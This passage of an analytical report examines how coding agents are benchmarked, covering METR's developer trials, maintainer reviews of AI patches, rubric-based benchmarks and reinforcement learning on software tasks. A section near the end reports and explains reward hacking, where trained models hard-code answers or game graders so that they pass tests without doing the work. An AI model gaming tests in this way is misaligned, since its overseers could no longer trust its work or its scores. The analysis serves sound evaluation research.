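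This seems to conflict with Continual Learning Bench, where the full record did at least as well as notes and playbooks. The results probably differ because of who chose what to keep. In *SWE Context Bench*, the researchers knew which earlier task mattered and supplied only that summary, and the benefit disappeared when agents had to choose. In Continual Learning Bench, a memory system has to select what to keep before the next task is known. A full record is long and noisy, but it doesn't omit facts that a later task might need.

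Long-context tests can't show whether a model learns from one task to the next. *SWE Context Bench* lists LoCoBench, which tests complex software engineering over long contexts, and LongCodeBench, which goes up to a million tokens. Both measure how well a model uses a large body of code within a single task. A model could excel at that and still be unable to tell which lessons from earlier tasks apply to the current one.

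### Failure to learn, or little left to learn

The small median gain on the codebase could mean that the agents missed things that would have helped them, or that little was worth remembering because they could quickly find what they needed in the code. Patel and Amodei would both expect the second explanation, so the result alone can't show which of them is right.

Some evidence favours the second explanation. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* found that written notes about a repository did not help, as we would expect if agents can easily read the same facts in the code. The contrast with the database sequence also favours it. Both sequences reward a system for getting the right answer in few steps, but nothing in the database explains its cryptic column names, and the median gain was 22% there, compared with 6% in the other sequence. That is roughly what we would expect from Patel's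 argument for work without a good written record. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the database sequence is twice as long and its questions repeatedly involve the same few tables.

The agents may also have known the two projects already. Asawa and colleagues say that general training should not be enough to do well on their sequences, and for this reason they reject sequences made by stringing together tasks from existing benchmarks. Yet tablib and tenacity are public projects, and the issues come from SWE-bench's pool. A model that learned in training where tablib keeps its main code would not need to learn it during the sequence.

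Asawa and colleagues normalise the gain in a way that makes it look even smaller. An agent would have to fix each issue in a single step to earn the maximum reward of 1.00, but even a maintainer would need to open a file, edit it, run the tests and submit. If a perfectly informed agent needed eight steps, the highest realistic reward would be 0.825, and the best overall system's normalised gain on the codebase would be about 31% instead of 23%.

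Other evidence suggests that agents do fail to learn. Four of the 12 systems did worse with experience, which should not happen if they had nothing to learn and ignored their memory, although chance could explain some of the decline. *SWE Context Bench* found that earlier tasks contained useful information, but that agents mostly failed to pick it out for themselves. A plausible reading is that agents have little need to remember a project's layout, because they can look it up, and would gain more from remembering the causes of past bugs.

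An experiment could separate the explanations by running each issue in four ways with the same model:

- with no memory
- with the agent's own memory of earlier issues
- with no memory, but with a short guide in which a maintainer explains how the project works and why past bugs happened, without giving away any fixes
- with no memory and an equally long guide to a different project, to check whether extra text is itself a distraction

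If the maintainer's guide helped a lot and the agent's own memory didn't, the agent would have failed to learn something useful. If neither helped, there may have been little to learn, or the model may be unable to use such knowledge even when given it. To tell which, researchers could have one group of programmers new to the project do all the issues in order and another group do only the last few. If the first group was no faster on those last issues, the sequence would be a poor test of learning for anyone. Asawa and colleagues are already collecting human results for some of their sequences.

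The experiment would also need private code that no model had seen in training. Researchers could then run it twice, once with the code unchanged and once with the comments, documentation and history removed. If Patel is right that the written record substitutes for memory, an agent's own experience should help it much more in the second run.

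## What maintainers know: a trial with developers and reviews of AI patches

Maintainers spend years learning things about a project that a model encounters for the first time in each session. METR has studied the value of this knowledge in two ways. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made experienced developers faster on their own projects. The trial found that AI slowed them down, but it used tools from early 2025, so this well-known result is now mainly of historical interest. METR later asked maintainers to judge AI patches (proposed sets of code changes) that had already passed a benchmark's tests.

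### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes) to it. The projects averaged about ten years in age and 1.1 million lines of code.

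Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI on it. When they could, they were free to use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted each change to the project as usual, dealt with the reviewers' comments, and reported their total working time. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens.

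In one task, a function that splits text into sentences was treating every extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer predicted the work would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes. Forecast errors this large don't bias the comparison, because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

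The trial measured the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and S was +19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when AI was allowed. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

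The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, according to METR (2026). It barely excludes zero, so the trial is much stronger evidence that these tools gave no large speedup than that they made work take a fifth longer.

The developers wrongly believed that AI sped them up. Before the trial they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. On average, a developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI would have thought it saved half an hour, when it had actually added 19 minutes. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which programmers estimate their own speedup.

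### Which causes concern knowledge of the codebase

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. Three of these concern the codebase.

In the second half of the trial, the developers rated their experience with each kind of task and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew well, but it could help a lot where they lacked knowledge. A developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a test function in their own project they hadn't known about.

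Another cause is the size and complexity of the projects. Developers described AI making edits in the wrong part of a long file, and introducing as many errors as it fixed during a large code reorganisation.

The remaining one is knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor and said it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd backward-compatibility case, and found such things very hard to convey to the model. The wholesaler's forgotten rounding dispute is the same kind of problem.

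These causes have different implications for what models can do. If a maintainer can fix something from memory in ten minutes, even a very good assistant can save little time, and writing the request and checking the answer may take longer than the fix. Familiarity can therefore explain a slowdown even when the model doesn't fail at anything. Only the unwritten knowledge and, to some extent, the size of the projects are evidence that the model lacked context.

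The other two likely causes were unreliable output and too much optimism about AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Because they thought AI was helping, they kept using it when they would have been faster without it.

This evidence is suggestive at best, since 246 tasks are too few to divide into many groups, and nobody assigned familiarity at random. But two other explanations for the slowdown look weak. One is inexperience with Cursor, which only 44% of the developers had used before. The slowdown was about as large for those who had used it as for those who hadn't, and it did not clearly shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The other is that developers did more than the task required when AI made it easy. They wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour with AI allowed, but those who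 reported taking on extra work slowed down less than the rest.

Earlier experiments, with weaker models, found that AI helped. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with AI, and field experiments at three companies with 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most. This fits the idea that AI helps people less when they already know the code, although the measures differ. Becker and colleagues point out that people can complete more tasks simply by dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

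### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, working on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026. A negative figure means that the developers were faster with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
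| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown. The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to risk having to work without AI.

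Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI would speed up, only two of the seven tasks left in the trial benefit from AI, and the measured saving is 14%. METR thinks its raw figures are probably too low for this reason.

It had also become hard for some developers to say how long a single task had taken, because they ran several agents at once or did an unrelated job while an agent worked. Others told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

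*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether a modest average hid large gains for some developers. The estimated speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who gained most. However, the reanalysis can't include tasks that developers never submitted, which are where the largest gains would be.

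METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models seem to speed developers up materially. Later evidence also suggests this, but none of it has a control group like the original trial's. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of the days when a person contributed, their merged work was estimated to require more than 24 hours of such an engineer's time.

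That would be hard to do without AI, but it's uncertain evidence about productivity in general. The estimates come from models rather than from timing people, the repository belongs to a company that makes coding agents, and work merged on one day may have started earlier. An engineer who reproduces a finished change also doesn't have to decide what the change should be.

Data from software companies show a possible downside. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Faros AI figures on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, the gains for individual developers had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the gains. Other things may have changed in these teams over the same period, but we would expect longer reviews if agents write code faster than the people who know the project can check it.

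The 19% slowdown may not hold for current tools, and we don't know how much they speed up expert maintainers. Many maintainers would rather turn down paid work than do without AI, which suggests they think the speedup is large. But they also thought so in early 2025, when the trial measured the slowdown.

### What the tests leave out

While trying to explain the slowdown, METR gave 18 of the trial's tasks to an autonomous agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks came from two of the projects and had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts (METR, 2025). METR staff then read one attempt for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be added to the project without changes.

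Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and two had other problems such as wordy or fragile code. One didn't work properly despite passing. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the average task had taken from scratch. The estimate is rough because the reviewers hadn't written the original changes.

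Tests leave out documentation and formatting, but these are the easier requirements to meet because large projects usually publish rules for them. Other requirements that tests leave out take more knowledge of the project. A patch may fix the reported bug but also tidy up 12 unrelated files, which a reviewer then has to read. It may add a function that duplicates an existing one. It may put the fix where the error appears, when the fault is in code that ran earlier and will cause another error later.

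One of METR's 18 tasks was to write a function that cuts text into pieces without splitting an emoji in half. The maintainer's version doesn't check the types of its inputs, while the agent's version starts with three type checks and raises an error if any fails. None of the maintainer's 26 tests tries an input of the wrong type, so the tests don't detect this difference. Whether the checks are an improvement or clutter depends on where the maintainers want inputs checked across the whole library.

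### When maintainers review patches that passed

METR did a larger review in 2026, this time with maintainers. Four of them, from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They accepted each one or requested changes, as they would for any pull request, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

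The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted, and rejected 32% of them. Maintainers differ in what they accept, and their standards may change over the years. On average, these maintainers still rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable.

To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human patches. If maintainers would accept a model's work on 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

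METR grouped the reasons for rejection into three main kinds. Some patches had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. Some solved the issue but broke other code. Others passed the tests without properly solving the issue, so part of the gap comes from weak tests rather than maintainers' special knowledge. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than its predecessor, but also produced more passing patches that didn't properly fix the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

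A model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how success is judged. METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's horizon on these issues at about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about eight minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Both figures are rough, because SWE-bench Verified has too narrow a range of task lengths to fit the curve well.

The comparison with human patches is unequal. Human authors usually revise their work after a first review, while the models had a single attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some patches from their own projects. But METR told them to ignore missing tests and removed the models' leftover debugging files, both of which helped the models. METR thinks better prompting could probably close much of the gap, and does not regard it as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities.

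It also isn't clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose about ten points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available when released. All five models are more than a year old, so the current rejection rate could be quite different.

### Turning a review into a score

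Having maintainers review every patch is slow, and two maintainers may disagree. In two recent benchmarks, experts write down their standards in advance so that a computer can apply them to any number of patches.

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. Ordinary hidden tests check whether the program works. Other criteria limit which files the agent may edit and how much it may change, and an AI model reads the code to judge its quality. The agent's own tests must fail when run on the old code, since a test that passes there would not have caught the bug.

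The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning that a patch which fails them could not go in. If c_i is the result on criterion i and w_i is its weight, the score is

score = 0 if any blocker fails, otherwise the sum of w_i × c_i

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program. It prints warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wants all of them to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function should add the word "warning:" and send the message to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. The agent has to write the function, find every warning in the code and change it to use the function.

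Some of the warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used `LOG_WARNING()` for the first line and sent the rest straight to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if the maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. One of the blockers therefore requires the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, so the patch scores zero however well it does on everything else.

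This is arguably harsh. The fault is real but small, and a reviewer could point it out in one sentence. Another maintainer might have accepted it, as the results for METR's 47 human patches suggest. A zero on FrontierCode means that the patch was not ready to merge, but it may have been nearly ready.

FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition also put more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. As with longer chains in Multi-step SWE, more blockers would lower the scores even if the work were no harder.

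Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that a good model alone is not enough. It chose not to publish the original tasks, which protects them from contamination but makes the criteria hard for outsiders to check.

ExpertCrowd-SWE, the 100-task benchmark from Toptal, has a milder rule than FrontierCode. A failed blocker caps the score below full credit, for example at 60%. The score drops to zero only if the patch fails a "gate", such as a rule against editing the project's own tests, and 14 of the tasks have one. A patch that earns 85% of the available credit but fails a blocker would score 60% under such a cap and zero under FrontierCode's rule.

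| | FrontierCode 2.0 | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | Maintainers of the projects | Engineers who know the codebase |
| Effect of a failed blocker | Score of zero | Score capped, for example at 60% |
| Role of an AI judge | Reviews code quality | Under 1% of the total weight |
| Best score at release | 45.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Comparing the two best scores directly would therefore be misleading. Despite its stated aim, ExpertCrowd-SWE also measures less of what a maintainer cares about, because most of its criteria test how the program behaves.

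Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated how many points each model lost to the blockers and gates. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model on this benchmark, would have scored 3.7 points higher without them. It fell 32.7 points short of full marks, so about nine-tenths of the shortfall came from criteria it didn't meet because part of the requested behaviour was missing or wrong. The gates can still decide the result on a single task. In one about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a system for running queued work, Opus 5.5 scored zero on every attempt, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is much weaker overall, averaged 75.6%.

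### Missing context or weak judgement

An agent can fail a maintainer's review because it lacked knowledge or because it made a poor decision with what it knew. In the jsonschema task, Opus 4.8 had the information it needed. It was asked to use the new function for every warning, and its prompt included the project's guidelines on testing and style. It still split a message between two routes, a poor design choice that it could have avoided without knowing any of the project's history.

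METR's first review supports this. Its staff read all 18 issues and concluded that none required private knowledge, because these projects hold their discussions in public and document their code well. The agent still left out documentation that the projects' standards required. Missing facts also cannot explain the failures on ExpertCrowd-SWE, which excludes tasks that depend on information from outside the repository.

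But because benchmarks leave such tasks out, their results don't measure how often missing facts matter at work. The developers in METR's trial chose tasks from their own lists, and they complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge. Both findings can be right because they cover different sets of tasks.

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing information more directly in *RealSWE*, by changing the request and keeping the rest of the task the same. They examined 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They then removed information from 381 of those benchmark tasks to match the developers' requests.

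With the shorter requests, the success rate of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The drop was about nine points on bug fixes and less than four on requests for new features. Stating what the program should do instead raised the success rate on bug fixes by about eight points, and giving the reason for a new feature raised it by up to seven. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's set-up made no measurable difference. An agent can often reproduce a crash by running the code, but it can't find out what the user would have preferred that way.

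Some of the benefit may arise because the hidden tests often accept only one behaviour, and a fuller request reveals which one. The effect is also modest compared with the failures that remain, since the best of the seven models solved only 53.9% of the tasks even with the original, detailed requests. Faulty tests account for some of the failures, and none of the seven was among the strongest models of late 2026, but most failures on these tasks evidently had some cause other than a short request.

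On the kinds of tasks that benchmarks include, weak judgement and incomplete work probably explain more failures than missing context does. In an old commercial system with few written records, missing context could easily explain more.

In a better experiment, before any agent attempted a task, the maintainer would write down every fact about the project that affects how they would do it and mark whether each fact appears in the repository. Some agents would then get only the request, some would also get the listed facts that appear in the repository, and some would get the request and all the listed facts. Other maintainers would review the patches without knowing what information each agent had received.

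If maintainers accepted many more patches only when agents had the facts from outside the repository, the main problem would be missing context, which better searching would not solve. If the facts from inside the repository were enough to raise acceptance, the agents could have found the information but either didn't look for it or didn't see that it mattered. If maintainers still rejected patches from agents that had all the facts, the problem would be the agents' judgement or skill. It would also help to give the same tasks to good programmers who are new to the project, because the contractors who worked on METR's own repository also lost marks on unfamiliar code.

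If an agent succeeded when given all the facts, that would show it can use a maintainer's knowledge once somebody has written it down. The developers in the trial had built up their knowledge over five years of changes and reviews. To test whether an agent can learn this way, researchers would have to withhold the facts, return each rejected patch with the reviewer's comments, and check whether reviewers raised the same objections to the agent's later patches.

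## Training on software tasks, and whether the gains reach other work

A request, a copy of a repository and a set of hidden tests are enough to grade or train a model. Researchers call this package an environment when a model practises on it. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Software benchmarks therefore partly measure the effect of this practice. How well they predict performance in other jobs depends on whether the practice also helps with work the model hasn't practised.

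### From a repository to a weight update

To turn the empty-search repair into an environment, a developer first puts the repository in a container, a sealed package with all the software the project needs, and confirms that the tests run there. The model then receives the request and works through a harness, as it would in a benchmark. It makes perhaps eight attempts, each on a fresh copy of the repository. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Hidden tests grade each attempt, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

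Suppose two of the eight attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.25. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward r_i with the average r̄:

A_i = r_i − r̄

A passing attempt gets +0.75 and a failing one gets −0.25. The training program then changes the weights θ in proportion to

Σ_i A_i Σ_t ∇ log π(y_{i,t} | c_{i,t}, θ)

Here y_{i,t} is what the model wrote at step t of attempt i, c_{i,t} is the context it had at that point, and π is the probability of that output. ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to make that output more likely. The update makes everything the model wrote in the two passing attempts slightly more likely and everything in the six failures slightly less likely. One update changes the model very little, so developers repeat the process over thousands of tasks.

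The model does learn from experience this way, but usually only before release, and only on tasks that somebody has prepared and can grade.

### One grade for hundreds of steps

An agent may issue hundreds of commands before the tests pass or fail, and the rule above applies the same A_i to all of them. If the agent spends 50 steps on a pointless search before fixing the bug, a pass reinforces the search as well as the fix. If it takes 299 good steps and then breaks the program with the last one, the failure discourages all 300. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

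With enough attempts, the errors average out, because useful steps turn up more often in passing attempts than in failing ones. Suppose reading a certain file first raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, and the model does this in four of eight attempts. The expected number of passes is 1.2 with the file and 0.8 without it, a difference that chance can easily hide. With 800 attempts, the expected numbers are 120 and 80, and the difference is fairly clear. A long run contains hundreds of such choices, and training has to separate their effects all at once.

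Long tasks also succeed less often. If a task has four independent parts and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole task with probability 1/16. The chance that a batch of eight attempts contains no success is

(15/16)⁸ ≈ 0.60

In such a batch, every reward equals the average, so every A_i is zero and the weights don't change. With eight parts instead of four, the probability of success falls to 1/256, and about 97% of batches leave the weights unchanged. For a 90% chance of at least one success, a developer would need 36 attempts at the four-part task and 589 at the eight-part one. Claude Opus 4.7's run on gotree cost $251. At that price, 36 attempts would cost about $9,000 for one update on one task.

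A task the model always passes is just as useless for training, because the rewards are again identical. The useful tasks are those the model sometimes passes. As it improves, it begins to pass these every time, which is one reason developers need so many tasks.

Developers can give partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, or split a long task into pieces that each have their own tests. Partial credit distinguishes a nearly finished program from an empty one, but it doesn't identify which of the 300 steps helped. Shorter pieces make it easier to tell which steps helped, but their tests can miss mistakes that cause trouble only later. The agent in the bicycle-hire example would earn full reward for storing times as minutes past midnight, because the harm appeared only two requests later.

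### Making tasks in bulk

Experts can take more than 40 hours to write one good task, as Cognition's maintainers did, so researchers have automated much of the work. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen and colleagues create new bugs by running old repairs backwards. The Django repair described earlier replaced a dollar sign with `\Z`. In reverse, it turns a correct validator into one that accepts a trailing line break, so it is an example of how a programmer might introduce such a bug. (The researchers excluded Django and every other project in SWE-bench Verified from their training data, to keep it separate from their tests.)

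Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 13,407 reversed bug fixes collected from 688 repositories, teaching it to read a correct file and write a change that breaks it. The system applies the change to a working repository, runs the tests, and keeps the result only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. Another AI model then writes a bug report that describes the symptoms without revealing that the bug is artificial.

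In the better of two versions, the trained model describes the bug as an ordinary coding instruction, and a second model carries out the instruction without knowing its purpose. Within five tries, this version produced a usable task for 94% of the starting points. When experienced engineers compared its bugs with real ones, they judged the artificial bug more likely to occur in practice 61.2% of the time. After 200 attempts on each file, 88% of the first version's usable changes were still unique.

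*SWE-Hub* (2026), from Baidu's Qianfan team, extends this kind of production to longer tasks. One agent gets each repository running and gives it a standard test command. Other parts of the system then plant small bugs, create faults whose symptoms appear far from their cause, or remove the code so an agent must rebuild it from a written specification. A cluster checks many candidates in parallel.

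All these methods are limited to tasks that fit in a container and that a test can check. The wholesaler's dispute over rounding would not make a usable task, because the second program is in another repository and nobody wrote down the reason for its rule. A model trained on these tasks gets plenty of practice at searching code but hardly any at recognizing when to ask a colleague.

### Training a model to build whole repositories

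*From Repositories to Training Environments*, published in November 2026, describes RepoFactory, a system that turns existing Python projects into long tasks. An agent must rebuild a complete project from a specification without seeing the original code or tests. The median project has about 4,200 lines in 26 files.

A construction agent installs each project in a container, confirms that all its tests pass without internet access, and writes the specification. It also checks the specification against the names that the tests import. This should prevent failures caused by names missing from the specification, like the `get_annotation` case in SWE-bench Verified.

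Then comes an evolving step, which the paper calls the Environment Evolution Loop. The agent revises the original code, the specification and the tests together, for up to 12 rounds, to raise a score:

Q = A × C × S

A is validity. It is 1 if the original program earns full marks and the untouched workspace earns none, and 0 otherwise. C measures how strongly the parts of the program depend on one another, and S measures the amount of work:

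C = R / N²

S = log₁₀(L) + log₁₀(1 + D) − 2

N is the number of functions, and R is the number of ordered pairs of functions in which the first can reach the second through a chain of calls, counting each function as reaching itself. L is the number of lines, and D is the number of outside libraries the program uses directly.

Suppose a valid project has 4,200 lines, four libraries and 100 functions, with 400 connected pairs. Then C is 0.04, S is about 2.32 and Q is about 0.093. Doubling the lines would raise Q by only 13%, while doubling the connected pairs would double it. The formula therefore gives a higher Q to programs with closely connected parts, and models often stalled on such connections in RoadmapBench.

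Calculating the score takes little compute because no model has to attempt the task. Repairing invalid environments also increased the number of valid ones from 169 to 347 in a sample of 500.

The researchers trained on these environments with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They had a large model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempt each of the 10,159 environments five times, and kept 10,947 runs that earned more than half the available marks and passed quality checks. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to reproduce what the large model had written in those runs.

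Copying a stronger model avoids the problem of batches with no successes. Even Qwen3.8-Max earned full marks in only 23.0% of runs on the fifth of environments with the smallest S, and in 13.4% on the fifth with the largest. The small model would presumably have succeeded much less often by itself. But copying doesn't solve the problem of credit, because the small model also learns from any useless steps in the runs it copies.

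The table shows the results in percent. The last column gives published scores for Qwen3.8-Max, the model it copied.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before training | Trained without evolving step | Trained with evolving step | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | Building a repository from a description | 23.8 | 41.3 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing Python projects | 65.8 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
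| SWE-bench Pro | Larger repairs and features | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 67.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repairs in several programming languages | 59.7 | 60.8 | 61.0 | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Varied command-line tasks | 33.7 | 39.3 | 40.5 | 86.6 |

The average gain across the five benchmarks was 8.5 points, but more than half of the total came from NL2Repo-Bench, which tests the same kind of work that the training covered. On the other four, the gain averaged about five points.

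The evolving step added 5.1 points on NL2Repo-Bench and between 0.2 and 2.5 on the others. Part of this gain may come from having more environments rather than better ones. In a stricter comparison, each version of the model trained on 2,000 runs from the same 1,000 starting environments at different stages of evolution. The score rose from 30.2% with environments from round three to 32.9% with those from round twelve when the agent aimed to raise S, and to 32.5% when it aimed to raise C. The number of environments had a larger effect. The score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 36.5% with 3,000 environments to 46.4% with 5,577, and had not levelled off.

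### When passing the test is not doing the work

The reward does not depend on how an attempt passed the tests. Suppose the hidden tests for a date converter use the same 20 dates as its documentation. One attempt produces a working converter and another produces a table of 20 stored answers. Both earn a reward of 1, so training makes both approaches more likely.

This problem gets worse as tasks get harder. Suppose a model tries a shortcut in one attempt out of 50, and the shortcut always passes the tests. If honest attempts succeed with probability 1/16, shortcuts account for about a quarter of the passes. If honest attempts succeed with probability 1/256, shortcuts account for 84% of them. Most of the reinforcement then goes to the shortcut, which the model uses more often in the next batch. Training on long tasks with weak tests is therefore especially likely to teach a model to cheat.

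Trained models do cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating, and agents tried to game the grading in 13.8% of SWE-Marathon runs. These findings don't show how much of the cheating came from reinforcement learning, because neither compares the same model before and after training.

Even without cheating, a model can learn to pass the tests while neglecting what they don't check. If the tests don't cover the documentation or whether other programmers can follow the code, training doesn't reward the model for improving either. This may partly explain METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

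A software benchmark is useful only if passing the tests usually means doing what was asked. Training with tests as the reward weakens that connection, because it reinforces anything that passes them. The score alone can't show whether a gain came from better engineering, better guesses about what the tests check, or more shortcuts.

*SWE-at-Scale* offers a rough check, because Chen and colleagues planted their test bugs in the same files as the SWE-bench Verified issues. Qwen3.8-Flash solved 97.0% of the original issues but only 37.0% of the new bugs from the better version of the system. The new bugs may be harder, and some of the AI-written reports may leave out necessary details. Still, the 60-point gap in the same code is a good reason not to treat the 97% as a measure of how well the model repairs those projects in general.

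The formula for Q could have the same weakness, since an agent can raise S by adding needless lines. But the later rounds produced better training data, so padding probably wasn't the main effect.

### Amodei's case and Patel's doubt

Patel and Amodei also argued about this kind of training in the interview where they disagreed about whether a codebase works as a memory. Amodei compared it to the history of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of writing, which he recalled as fan fiction, and getting better at predicting that writing did little to help it predict other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, a model given a list of houses with their sizes and prices could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough statistical regression.

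He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, developers need enough variety in their training environments for the model to find methods that work in general, rather than an environment for every skill. He was almost sure this would extend to work that nobody can check automatically, and said, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't."

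Patel's doubt came from his reading of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Patel argued that a model that could learn as people do should not need specially built environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser. He found it odd that companies pay for environments that teach models to use Slack if models are about to learn such things on the job. He also thought Amodei's emphasis on checkable tasks suggested a lack of confidence in generalisation, since people get better at both checkable and uncheckable tasks.

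Amodei accepted that it is puzzling that models need trillions of words of text, far more than any person ever sees. He suggested that training falls between human evolution and human learning, and that learning within the context window falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He guessed that the difference between how models and people learn probably doesn't matter in practice. He expected that if he was wrong about hard-to-check work, models would still master the checkable tasks, but only some of that ability would carry over to the rest.

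Amodei and Patel are partly discussing different things. Amodei is mostly predicting what a model will be able to do after enough training, while Patel is asking whether it acquires skills as a person does. Both could be right, since developers might build enough training environments to cover most office work and still have a model that learns slowly on the job.

Amodei gave no measurements to support his claim about generalisation. He said that results on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other reinforcement learning tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of training time. But this shows only that training improves results on the tasks a model is trained on, which Patel did not dispute.

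### How far the gains carried within software

The RepoFactory experiment measures transfer more directly, because it tested the same small model before and after training. The small model learned by copying Qwen3.8-Max, so the large model's scores are a rough ceiling. Training closed about 70% of the gap between the two models on NL2Repo-Bench, 32% on SWE-bench Verified, 21% on SWE-bench Pro and 13% on Terminal-Bench. These percentages are approximate because the published scores for Qwen3.8-Max may come from a different harness, but the benefit clearly shrinks as the work becomes less like the training. The training focused on Python projects, and the smallest gain, 1.3 points, was on SWE-bench Multilingual.

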